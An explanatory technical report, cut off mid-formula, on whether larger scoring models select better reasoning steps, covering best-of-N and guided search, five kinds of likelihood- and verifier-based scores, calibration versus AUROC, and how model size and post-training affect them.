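# Does a larger scoring model choose better reasoning? Evaluator size and the reliability of likelihood-based judgements

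## What does a scoring model do when it guides reasoning?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same model, given the same mathematics problem ten times, may therefore write seven wrong solutions and three right ones. Verifier-guided reasoning uses this variation. One model, the generator, produces several solutions or several possible next steps. A second model, the scoring model or scorer, gives each one a number, and the method keeps the one with the highest number. A scorer prompted or trained to tell correct work from incorrect work is usually called a verifier.

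*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) counts guiding reasoning with a scoring model among the methods of test-time scaling, which spend extra computation while a model answers instead of while it trains. The scorer is usually a language model too, so anyone who builds such a system must decide how large it should be. A large scorer can take less time than one might expect because, as long as it only reads, it can process all the tokens of a text in parallel, while a generator must produce them one after another. This is a reason to pair a small generator with a large scorer, but whether the pairing is worthwhile depends on when the scorer makes its choice and what its score means.

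### Choosing at the end, choosing along the way

The simplest procedure is best-of-N. The generator writes N complete solutions to a problem $q$, independently of one another. The scorer gives each solution $x_i$ a score $s(q, x_i)$, and the system returns the solution with the highest score:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{i} \; s(q, x_i)$$

The scorer makes a single choice after all the solutions are complete, so even a good scorer cannot help when none of them is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, drew eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on seven benchmarks. On average, at least one of the eight was correct for 74.7% of the problems, which is the accuracy a perfect scorer would have reached. A majority vote over the final answers, which uses no scorer, reached 66.2%. The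 team's first three trained scorers reached between 64.4% and 65.5%.

The ceiling on accuracy depends on the generator. If each solution has probability $p$ of being right, at least one of $N$ is right with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) solve this for $N$ and find that a perfect scorer needs $N = \log(1-C)/\log(1-p)$ solutions, rounded up, to reach a target accuracy $C$. For $C = 0.9$, that is 22 solutions when $p$ is 0.1 and 230 when $p$ is 0.01.

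Guided search uses the scorer to choose between candidates while the solution is still being written. The most common form is beam search, in which the system holds K unfinished solutions. The generator writes M candidate next steps for each, the scorer rates all K × M extended texts, and the system keeps the K best for the next round. With K and M both at 4, it discards twelve of sixteen candidates at every step. A step is usually a paragraph of the solution, though *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (Chegini and Feizi, 2026) uses chunks of 10 to 100 tokens. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) places best-of-N and greedy search at opposite ends of one scale. With a fixed budget of N candidates, keeping N separate solutions and writing one continuation for each gives best-of-N, while keeping a single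 solution and writing N continuations for it gives greedy search, which commits to one step at a time.

The argument for choosing early is that a small generator's solutions often go wrong in their first few steps, each in its own way. Chegini and Feizi point out that even a strong scorer can only choose among failures if it is applied after the solutions are finished. Guided search can discard a bad step before later steps build on it. But if the scorer underrates a good step, the search drops that branch and no later score can recover it, while an overrated bad step uses up search budget that the good branches needed. Guided search also cannot supply a step that the generator never proposes.

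Guided search is also harder for the scorer, which must rate an argument before it reaches a conclusion. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured this with a 7-billion-parameter generator and a trained scorer of the same size. The correlation between score and eventual correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Across 23 sets of mathematical problems, best-of-8 averaged 72.7% and the best beam search 71.9%, a difference within the noise, although the search generated many more tokens. The paper tested one pair of models from the 2024–25 generation, and its result is better evidence of that scorer's weakness in mid-solution than of how guided search performs in general.

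*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which the generator proposes one step at a time and the system accepts it with a probability equal to its score, or to a power of its score for stricter guidance. After five rejections, the system picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. A good step with a poor score therefore has some chance of being kept, whereas strict beam search would discard it. The system builds several solutions separately in this way and chooses the final answer by a vote among them.

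### Five kinds of score

Researchers get the score from a model in at least five ways, and these do not measure the same thing.

The first needs no training and no question to the scorer. Let $h$ be the problem and the solution so far, and $c$ a candidate step with tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$ The likelihood score is the average log-probability that the scorer assigns to those tokens:

$$\ell(c \mid h) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j=1}^{|c|} \log p(c_j \mid h, c_{<j})$$

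Dividing by the length $|c|$ keeps long steps from scoring lower merely because they are long, though some length bias remains. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) states the underlying assumption that reliable text gets high probability and unreliable text gets low probability. That paper also uses a stricter variant, the log-probability of the least likely token in the step.

The assumption may not hold, because text can be probable for reasons unrelated to its truth. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) gives an example in which a model first assigned a wrong answer, "3", a probability of 4.9%. Once that answer was in the text, the model assigned a probability of 97.7% to repeating it as the final answer. The second probability reflects agreement with the earlier text, and an average over the whole solution combines the probabilities of such repeated tokens with those of the tokens where reasoning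 takes place.

P(True) asks the scorer about the text instead. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer and took the probability it gave to the answer's being true. With $y$ for the proposed solution and $I$ for an instruction such as "Is this correct?", a convenient form is

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{yes} \mid q, y, I)}{p(\text{yes} \mid q, y, I) + p(\text{no} \mid q, y, I)}$$

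*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) applies the same formula to the tokens "1" and "0". Using the probability is better than using the verdict alone because it can separate two solutions that both get "yes", for example when one "yes" has probability 0.97 and the other 0.55. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) extends the idea to scales with up to twenty grades, and using the full distribution over the grades left no ties between candidates.

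A third score requires someone to know the right answer already. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, compute the average log-probability $L_i$ of the correct answer $a^*$, which has $T$ tokens, after the first $i$ steps of a solution, and take the difference that each step makes:

$$L_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a^*_t \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_i, a^*_{<t}), \qquad \Delta_i = L_i - L_{i-1}$$

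A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the step made the correct answer more probable for this model, and a negative one means that it made the answer less probable. A positive value does not guarantee that the step is valid, because a lucky guess at the answer would also raise $L_i$. Zhou and colleagues use $\Delta_i$ to reward useful steps during training, where answers are available. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a similar quantity to grade reasoning about audio, with a scorer of only 1.5 billion parameters. A new problem has no known answer $a^*$, so *STEP* (2026) uses the model's own final answer instead. This removes the need for an answer key, but it measures how the model's confidence develops, and a model can become steadily more confident in a wrong answer.

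A process reward model, or PRM, is a model trained to give each reasoning step a probability of being correct. In the notation of *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), $E_t = 0$ means that step $t$ has no error, and

$$r_t = p(E_t = 0 \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_t), \qquad R = \prod_{t} r_t$$

Multiplying the step scores penalizes long solutions, because ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. Some systems therefore use the lowest or last step score.

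The meaning of $r_t$ depends on the training labels. Human annotators can mark each step right or wrong. A cheaper method is to have a generator complete the solution several times from that step and count how often it reaches the known answer. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, who tried eight completions per step, stress that this method estimates the chance of eventual success rather than the correctness of the step, because a generator may reach the right answer from a wrong step or miss it from a right one. They use the term "value model" only for a scorer that predicts success. The distinction matters in guided search because a correct step may make no progress. Fadeeva and colleagues found that a restatement of the problem can earn a high correctness score while the solution remains unlikely to succeed, so they multiply the two kinds of estimate.

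Last, a generative verifier writes out a check before it gives a verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, sample K written checks $v_1, \dots, v_K$ of the same solution and average the probability of "yes" after each:

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{yes} \mid q, y, v_i, I)$$

They usually set K to 32. In one of their hand-picked examples, a household replaces a $60 cable package with one streaming service at $10 and two more at $10 each, with 20% off the pair. The solution overlooked the word "each" and charged $8 for the pair instead of $16. A conventional trained verifier, which outputs a number directly, scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recomputed the price in its written check and scored the solution 0.0015.

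### One problem, two candidate steps

Suppose the problem is "A coat costs 80 euros after a 20% reduction. What did it cost before?" The answer is 100 euros. The generator produces two possible next steps.

- Step A: "The reduction is 20% of 80, which is 16 euros, so the coat originally cost 80 + 16 = 96 euros."
- Step B: "80 is what stays when a fifth goes, so 4 parts are 80 and a part is 20."

Step A is worded like a textbook but takes the percentage of the wrong price. Step B is correct, though clumsily worded. All scores in the table are invented for illustration.

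| Score (invented numbers) | Step A: fluent, wrong | Step B: awkward, right | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −0.40 | −1.10 | A |
| P(True) | 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70 | 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.60 | A |
| Change in log-probability of "100" | log 0.05 − log 0.20 = −1.39 | log 0.60 − log 0.20 = +1.10 | B |
| Process reward model | 0.35 | 0.85 | B |
| Generative verifier, three checks | (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.29 | (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.85 | B |

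A gets the higher likelihood score because its wording is ordinary: its tokens have a typical probability of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for B. P(True) also wrongly favours A, but for a different reason. Both sums in A are correct, and a verdict given without written work may check only that. A written check can show that 20% off 96 is 76.80, not 80. One of the three invented checks misses this error, but averaging them keeps the miss from changing the choice.

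Greedy search with the likelihood score would now keep A, and the solution would very probably end at 96. Under best-of-N, a solution that begins with A and another that begins with B would both run to the end, and the same scorer could still rank 100 above 96. The formulas don't require these particular numbers, though. A scorer that models percentages better might assign A a low probability from the words "of 80" onwards, and the hope that larger likelihood scorers will choose better reasoning rests on cases like that.

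### How to tell whether a score is any good

A scorer is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.8 are correct. The common summary is expected calibration error, which sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct solutions.

Discrimination is the ability to put correct work above incorrect work, whatever the numbers are. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one:

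$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{incorrect}})$$

Ties count half, so coin-flipping gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

A scorer can have either property without the other. Halving every score ruins calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged. A scorer that outputs 0.3 for every solution, from a generator that is right 30% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between solutions. Park and colleagues note that best-of-N and beam search need only the order of the scores. Calibration matters when a system treats the score as a probability, for instance to decide how many solutions to generate. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the score this way to stop once a candidate passes a threshold. The PRMs that Park and colleagues tested tended to overestimate the chance of success, most of all with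 weak generators and hard, unfamiliar problems. This is partly because success depends on which generator will finish the solution, and the PRM isn't given that information.

AUROC can also be misleading, because researchers often compute it over solutions to many problems at once. A scorer can then do well merely by giving high scores on easy problems and low scores on hard ones. This doesn't help in best-of-N, which compares solutions to the same problem.

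If the scorer must accept or reject solutions, a threshold converts its scores into decisions. The true positive rate is then the share of correct solutions that it accepts, the true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, or one minus the true negative rate. Any one of these rates alone can make a scorer look much better than it is. ProcessBench is a benchmark of 3,400 model-written solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. On its Omni-MATH problems, a PRM that Zhang and colleagues at Qwen trained on a public set of automatic labels correctly accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions but located the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. A PRM trained on human labels accepted fewer sound solutions, 86.3%, but located the first error in 29.8% of the flawed ones.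 As best-of-8 selectors, the two were almost level, at 64.3% and 64.9% respectively, averaged over seven benchmarks. This is possible because a scorer that accepts nearly every solution may still give the better one the highest score.

### What "stronger" can mean

When people call one scorer stronger than another, they may mean that it has more parameters, is better at solving the problems itself, or was better trained for checking. These often go together, but when they don't, the report's question about size is easy to confuse with questions about ability or training.

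*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* reports ProcessBench results in which larger models did not always score higher. The measure is F1, which is high only if a model both accepts correct solutions and locates errors in flawed ones. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, scored 61.2. A model with fewer than half as many parameters scored 75.5; it had been trained in long step-by-step problem solving, but not as a checker. Two 7-billion-parameter PRMs from the same model family, trained as checkers with different labels, scored 73.5 and 56.2. The largest model therefore came third of the four, and the two PRMs were 17 points apart despite having the same number of parameters.

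Strength is best used in the second sense, the ability to solve the same problems, with parameter count as a rough proxy. Even in that sense, the comparison above doesn't isolate strength, because the 32-billion-parameter model also wrote at length before each verdict, while a PRM writes nothing. These scorers date from 2024 and early 2025, but research still uses them. In November 2026, Fadeeva and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter PRM of that generation as their main scorer. To isolate the effect of size, an experiment has to vary the parameter count while keeping the training and the method of checking fixed, as Kadavath and colleagues did with four models of one series, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

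## Why would a larger model give more accurate probabilities?

The case for a larger scorer starts from the way developers train language models. They take a very large collection of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the model to lower its log loss. This is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token that actually comes next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(y_j \mid y_{<j})$$

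The likelihood score of a candidate step is this quantity with the sign reversed, computed on the step.

Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities are true. If an event happens with frequency $q$ and a model gives it probability $p$, the average loss is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which has its minimum at $p=q$. For an event that happens 70% of the time, a probability of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.611 (using natural logarithms), while 0.9 gives 0.765 and 0.5 gives 0.693. Larger models reach lower loss. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, recall earlier findings that loss falls along a straight line when plotted against model size on logarithmic scales. It seems to follow that a larger model's probabilities are closer to the true ones.

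Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why training should produce calibration. Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple rule would then lower the loss by moving some of that probability to other answers whenever the model puts 70% on one. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule of this kind can lower its loss. To apply the theorem to real models, they explicitly assume that long training on log loss leaves no such simple improvements to make.

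### Two components of the loss

A scorer's log loss adds up two different faults. Let $s$ be the score and $c(s)$ the share of items with that score that are correct. Then

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[H(c(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(c(s)\,\|\,s)\big]$$

Here $H(c)=-c\log c-(1-c)\log(1-c)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the score is known. The KL term is the calibration error, the extra loss from stating $s$ when the real frequency is $c(s)$. The first term falls only when the scorer separates correct items from incorrect ones more sharply. Three invented scorers show the difference on a set of items, half of which are correct.

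| Scorer | Score given | Share correct at that score | Log loss | Part due to calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 always | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.1 | 90% or 10% | 0.325 | 0 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.99 or 0.01 | 90% or 10% | 0.470 | 0.144 | 0.90 |

A is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between items. B is also calibrated, and it separates the items well. C ranks the items exactly as B does, so it would select the same candidates every time, but its probabilities are too extreme, which makes its loss higher. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged.

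Such a rescaling can also measure the calibration part of the loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) does this for next-token predictions by fitting a correction whose only input is the model's probabilities. Any loss the correction removes was calibration error, though an imperfect correction may miss some of it. For C, the correction that turns 0.99 into 0.9 and 0.01 into 0.1 removes all 0.144 of the calibration error.

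Real scorers come close to these cases. Shen asked Gemma3-1B, a model with one billion parameters, to state its confidence in its answers to school science questions. It was right 25.5% of the time but stated high confidence, giving a calibration error of 0.687. A fitted rescaling reduced the error to 0.030, but AUROC was 0.516, so the corrected model was nearly equivalent to scorer A.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair like B and C, two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether other models' answers were right. One was trained on answers to exam questions and the other on answers to trivia questions. On trivia, their AUROCs were nearly equal (0.896 and 0.895), but the exam-trained version had a calibration error of 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained version. Rescaling the exam-trained version's scores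 with 5% of the trivia data reduced its error to 0.031.

A larger model's lower loss therefore doesn't, on its own, show whether its selections will improve. Going from A to B lowers loss by 0.368 and replaces a useless scorer with a useful one, while going from C to B lowers loss by 0.144 and changes no selections. A fourth scorer that gave only probabilities of 0.9999 or 0.0001 and was right 95% of the time would even select better than B despite having a higher loss, 0.461.

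Nakkiran and colleagues provide partial evidence about which component shrinks as models grow. They drew 50 responses to each question from models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, grouped the responses by meaning, and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and those under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest. More accurate base models did not have smaller calibration errors. If calibration is already good at the smallest sizes, most of what a larger base model gains on such questions must be separation. However, the study measured models' confidence in their own answers, whereas a scorer has to rate someone else's.

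### The likely text and the correct reasoning

The larger difficulty is that models are trained to predict which text comes next, whereas the scorer has to judge which reasoning is correct. In the example of the coat reduced by 20%, the wrong step took the percentage of the reduced price. Many people make that mistake, and a perfect predictor of human text would give it the probability with which people make it. A larger model comes closer to that predictor. It may also recognise from the context that a careful author is writing and lower the probability of the error, but the training loss does not guarantee this. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining imitates people and that their analysis does not separate the truth from what humans say.

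Likelihood can be a poor guide to correctness on questions about common misconceptions. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answer TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular errors. The total log-probability of the model's answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.479, slightly worse than chance. P(True), which they obtained by asking the same model whether its answer was good, had an AUROC of 0.708. On questions from medical entrance exams, where the wrong answers are less often popular beliefs, likelihood did nearly as well as P(True), with an AUROC of 0.633 compared with 0.639.

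Likelihood scores also depend on wording. A model divides its probability among all the ways of saying the same thing, so a correct answer with many natural phrasings can have a low probability for each one. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They avoided the problem by labelling the options with letters and measuring the probability of each letter. A free-form reasoning step has no such label, so its score reflects phrasing as well as content. Since the loss counts every token, a model can also lower it by predicting names, punctuation and style better, without improving on the few tokens that decide whether a proof holds.

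Finally, the argument assumes text like the training text, but a scorer reads text written by another model. Cao and colleagues compared base models of up to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming solutions. A model's average uncertainty per token on its own writing should equal its log loss on human writing, but the uncertainty climbs as the generated text gets longer, because small errors become part of the context for the next token. For prose, the gap between the two shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so larger models were hardly better. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, a moderate improvement.

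The study's explanation assumes that a model goes off course whenever it writes a token that appeared only once among its $m$ training tokens. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token falls as $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of writing such a token shrinks as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. In ordinary prose, $\alpha$ is near 1, so the exponent is near zero and more data barely helps. For the code, $\alpha$ was 1.5, so the exponent is −1/3 and the chance falls faster. The study didn't include mathematical reasoning, and its models continued their own text, whereas a scorer would read someone else's. It still shows that a large improvement in log loss on human text can come with almost no improvement on machine-written text.

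Asking for P(True) avoids some of these problems because the model then assigns a probability to a verdict. But training with log loss makes that probability accurate only to the extent that the training text contained similar questions followed by reliable verdicts, which has to be determined empirically.

### What Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022

The paper by Kadavath and colleagues is the usual source for the claim that larger models are better calibrated. Its four base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, answered all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests. With lettered options, calibration error fell in almost all cases as the models grew, and also when the prompt included solved examples. The 52-billion-parameter model was close to calibrated even on TruthfulQA and on a set of logic questions that were hard for it.

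The result depended on the question format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out its chosen answer in full, which is the default in BIG-Bench. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and the largest model used that option too rarely, even after seeing examples. In the true-or-false format that P(True) uses, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The proposed answers in that test came from the options of existing tests.

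The models' own answers were harder to judge. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 0.5 for typical answers and calibration was poor. With twenty examples, calibration became reasonably good. The examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, so their effect resembled a step from C to B. They may help by showing the model how often proposed answers are correct in this particular task, which it cannot learn from pretraining.

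Two of the paper's findings complicate the claim that larger models give more accurate probabilities. First, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks. Both improve as models grow, but a model that is accurate on a task is not necessarily well calibrated on it. Second, a small model can look as well calibrated as a large one by giving all its answers a low probability when nearly all of them are wrong. On difficult code and mathematics problems, the smallest models got nearly everything wrong, so a P(True) near zero for every answer was well calibrated and had a good Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

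### What happens after post-training

The log-loss argument covers base models, but most general-purpose models that people use as scorers have been trained further. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards responses that people rate highly. These models appeared badly miscalibrated, but one adjustment, raising the temperature to $T=2.5$, largely corrected this on three different tests. When there are two options, this divides the log-odds of each answer by $T$, so a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86. A temperature of about 2.1 would turn scorer C's probabilities into B's.

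That repair is limited because dividing log-odds by a positive number can never move a probability from above one half to below it. So, as Shen states, if a model's probabilities are always above 0.5 and it is right less than half the time, its calibration error must stay above 0.5 minus its accuracy, whatever the temperature. Of the 22 combinations of model and test in Shen's study, this limit applied to eight. For Gemma3-1B on the science questions, the best temperature left an error of 0.262. The rescaling that reached 0.030 adds an offset to the log-odds, so it can move a probability across one half.

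Calibration also depends on the kind of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate good responses, both trained with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. The third version was further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using a loss that is not lowest at true probabilities, and it was markedly miscalibrated. Reasoning step by step before answering also worsened calibration on mathematics, even in base models, which became underconfident. On school mathematics, their most frequent answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only if a model can tell in advance how its answers will be distributed, and with long reasoning it usually can't.

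Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This happens because the reward equals the total probability the model puts on correct solutions, so putting everything on one correct solution earns the maximum, and keeping some doubt never earns more. Any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward, so Ma and colleagues go too far in claiming that every optimum concentrates on a single solution. Still, concentration is enough to produce overconfidence on problems the model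 gets wrong.

In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), training on correctness alone lowered Qwen3-8B's overall calibration error on mathematics from 0.474 to 0.174, while accuracy rose from 44.0% to 71.7%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence is accuracy plus calibration error, which gives 0.91 before training and 0.89 after. In that case, calibration error fell mainly because accuracy rose, with little change in confidence. AUROC also improved, from 0.640 to 0.820. Training on correctness alone can therefore leave a model overconfident and still make its confidence more useful for ranking.

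It is still unclear whether a different reward can repair calibration without reducing accuracy. Ma and colleagues rewarded the reasoning and the confidence the model states afterwards separately, and reported that calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128 with no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* ran the method on an 8-billion-parameter model and found a calibration error of 0.222, higher than the 0.174 from ordinary training.

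Post-training can also make a score depend on who appears to have written the text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as a user's. A comparison of scorers therefore has to present the text to each of them in the same way.

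### Calibration and size in newer models

Recent comparisons often find that larger models have lower calibration error, but this is seldom because they express doubt more accurately. Shen tested eleven instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025, by asking each for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. Median confidence was between 80 and 100 at every size on both sets of questions. In the Qwen2.5 series, calibration error on the science questions fell from 0.497 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.023 at 14 billion, while accuracy rose from 33.7% to 91.8%. Calibration improved because accuracy rose to match confidence that was already high. AUROC rose only from 0.522 to 0.655, and Gemma3-12B had an AUROC of 0.509 despite 89.2% accuracy.

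The same effect could be behind results for the frontier models of early 2026. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions, some of which nobody could answer without special access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. In every family, the larger model of a generation had the better (lower) Brier score. The widest gap was between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 0.103, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Flash-Lite did worse than guessing and always stating 25% confidence, which would score 0.1875 on these four-option questions. The reasoning setting also affected scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low setting and 0.117 at the standard one, although the underlying model was the same. The Brier score rewards accuracy, separation and calibration together, so the ranking by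 size does not show how size affects each of them.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared three models of different sizes at equal accuracy by keeping only the questions from a hard exam set that all three got right (780) or all three got wrong (656). The Brier score got worse as the models grew. The comparison covers only three models, and only questions that were easy for all of them or too hard for all of them. Still, the result is what one would expect if larger models are more confident in general and are usually right often enough to justify that confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests whether confidence estimates hold up when the wording of a text varies, found only a mild and often inconsistent improvement with size.

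### Is a small model's confidence as good as a large one's?

Kapikiran and colleagues reported in September 2026 that accuracy rises with model size while the quality of the confidence signal stays level, which seems to contradict the case for larger scorers. They tested five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published. Besides TruthfulQA, they used 1,531 questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 1,000 from MedMCQA, a set of medical ones. Each model wrote its own answers and judged them by nine methods. The results below are for P(True), the simplest of the methods that ask the model for a judgement.

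| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy / AUROC | MMLU: accuracy / AUROC | MedMCQA: accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% / 0.708 | 55.8% / 0.622 | 42.2% / 0.639 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0% / 0.509 | 60.0% / 0.506 | 40.1% / 0.500 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.7% / 0.731 | 48.1% / 0.663 | 30.9% / 0.675 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% / 0.712 | 38.5% / 0.668 | 19.1% / 0.669 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 36.5% / 0.572 | 34.9% / 0.669 | 20.2% / 0.652 |

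The paper describes its result as stable calibration, but its "Calibration-AUC" is AUROC, which measures discrimination rather than calibration. The results also look level because they use whichever of the nine methods worked best for each model and question set. With a single method they vary much more. GPT-OSS-120B was at chance with P(True) on all three sets, perhaps because it is a reasoning model that had to give its verdict in one letter. On the medical questions, the plain likelihood of its answers reached an AUROC of 0.743.

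More importantly for choosing a scorer, each model judged its own answers, so no two models faced the same task. A stronger model makes fewer blatant mistakes, and the mistakes it still makes are harder for it to detect. As an invented example, suppose half of a weak model's wrong answers are blatant and half are subtle. It ranks correct answers above the blatant errors every time and above the subtle ones 60% of the time, so its AUROC is 0.80. A stronger model makes only subtle errors and ranks correct answers above them 70% of the time, so its AUROC is 0.70, even though it judges subtle errors better than the weak model does. AUROC can therefore stay level across model sizes even when judgement improves greatly.

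A system designer needs to compare scorers on the same answers. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 by having models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier for models of all sizes to judge. When each model judges its own answers, as in the invented example, a larger model is therefore a better judge but has harder answers to judge. In the study, self-judgement still improved with size in almost all cases, so the two effects do not always cancel out completely.

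Recent work finds little sign that a model has special access to its own uncertainty that would help it judge its own answers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained small classifiers on models' internal activations to predict whether a model's answer was right. On mathematics, classifiers trained on a different model's activations did as well as those trained on the model's own. Xiao and colleagues reached the same conclusion using whole models as judges.

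Xiao and colleagues also compared newer models on the same answers. They trained versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to judge whether given answers to MMLU questions were right. On answers written by the 12-billion-parameter model, the judges' accuracies were 77.2%, 79.6% and 82.9%, in order of size, and their calibration errors were 0.026, 0.028 and 0.022. On answers from the other two models, the larger judges were again more accurate, and all three were about equally well calibrated. This fits the theory, because these judges learned by minimising log loss on correctness labels, which trained them to predict whether an answer was correct rather than how likely its text was. Trained verifiers, including many process reward models, also learn from such labels, whereas untrained likelihood scorers do not.

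A further test by Xiao and colleagues suggests that a better judge gains its advantage by comparing the answer with what it has learned. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B are almost the same size, but Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. When both were trained to judge Llama's answers, Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.875 and Llama 0.788. When the judges saw only the question and had to predict whether Llama would get it right, Qwen's lead almost disappeared, at 0.753 against 0.747. The two models were therefore about equally good at recognising hard questions.

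## How much does a better score improve the selection?

A larger scorer improves best-of-N selection only if it ranks solutions to the same problem better. Xiao and colleagues' judges could recognise hard questions without seeing an answer, but that ability does not help to choose between solutions to the same question.

### Ranking solutions to the same problem

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are correct, but only one response to the hard question is. If every response to the easy question scores 1 and every response to the hard one scores 0, the AUROC over all twenty is 0.9. Within each question all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the selection is random.

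Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into its two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

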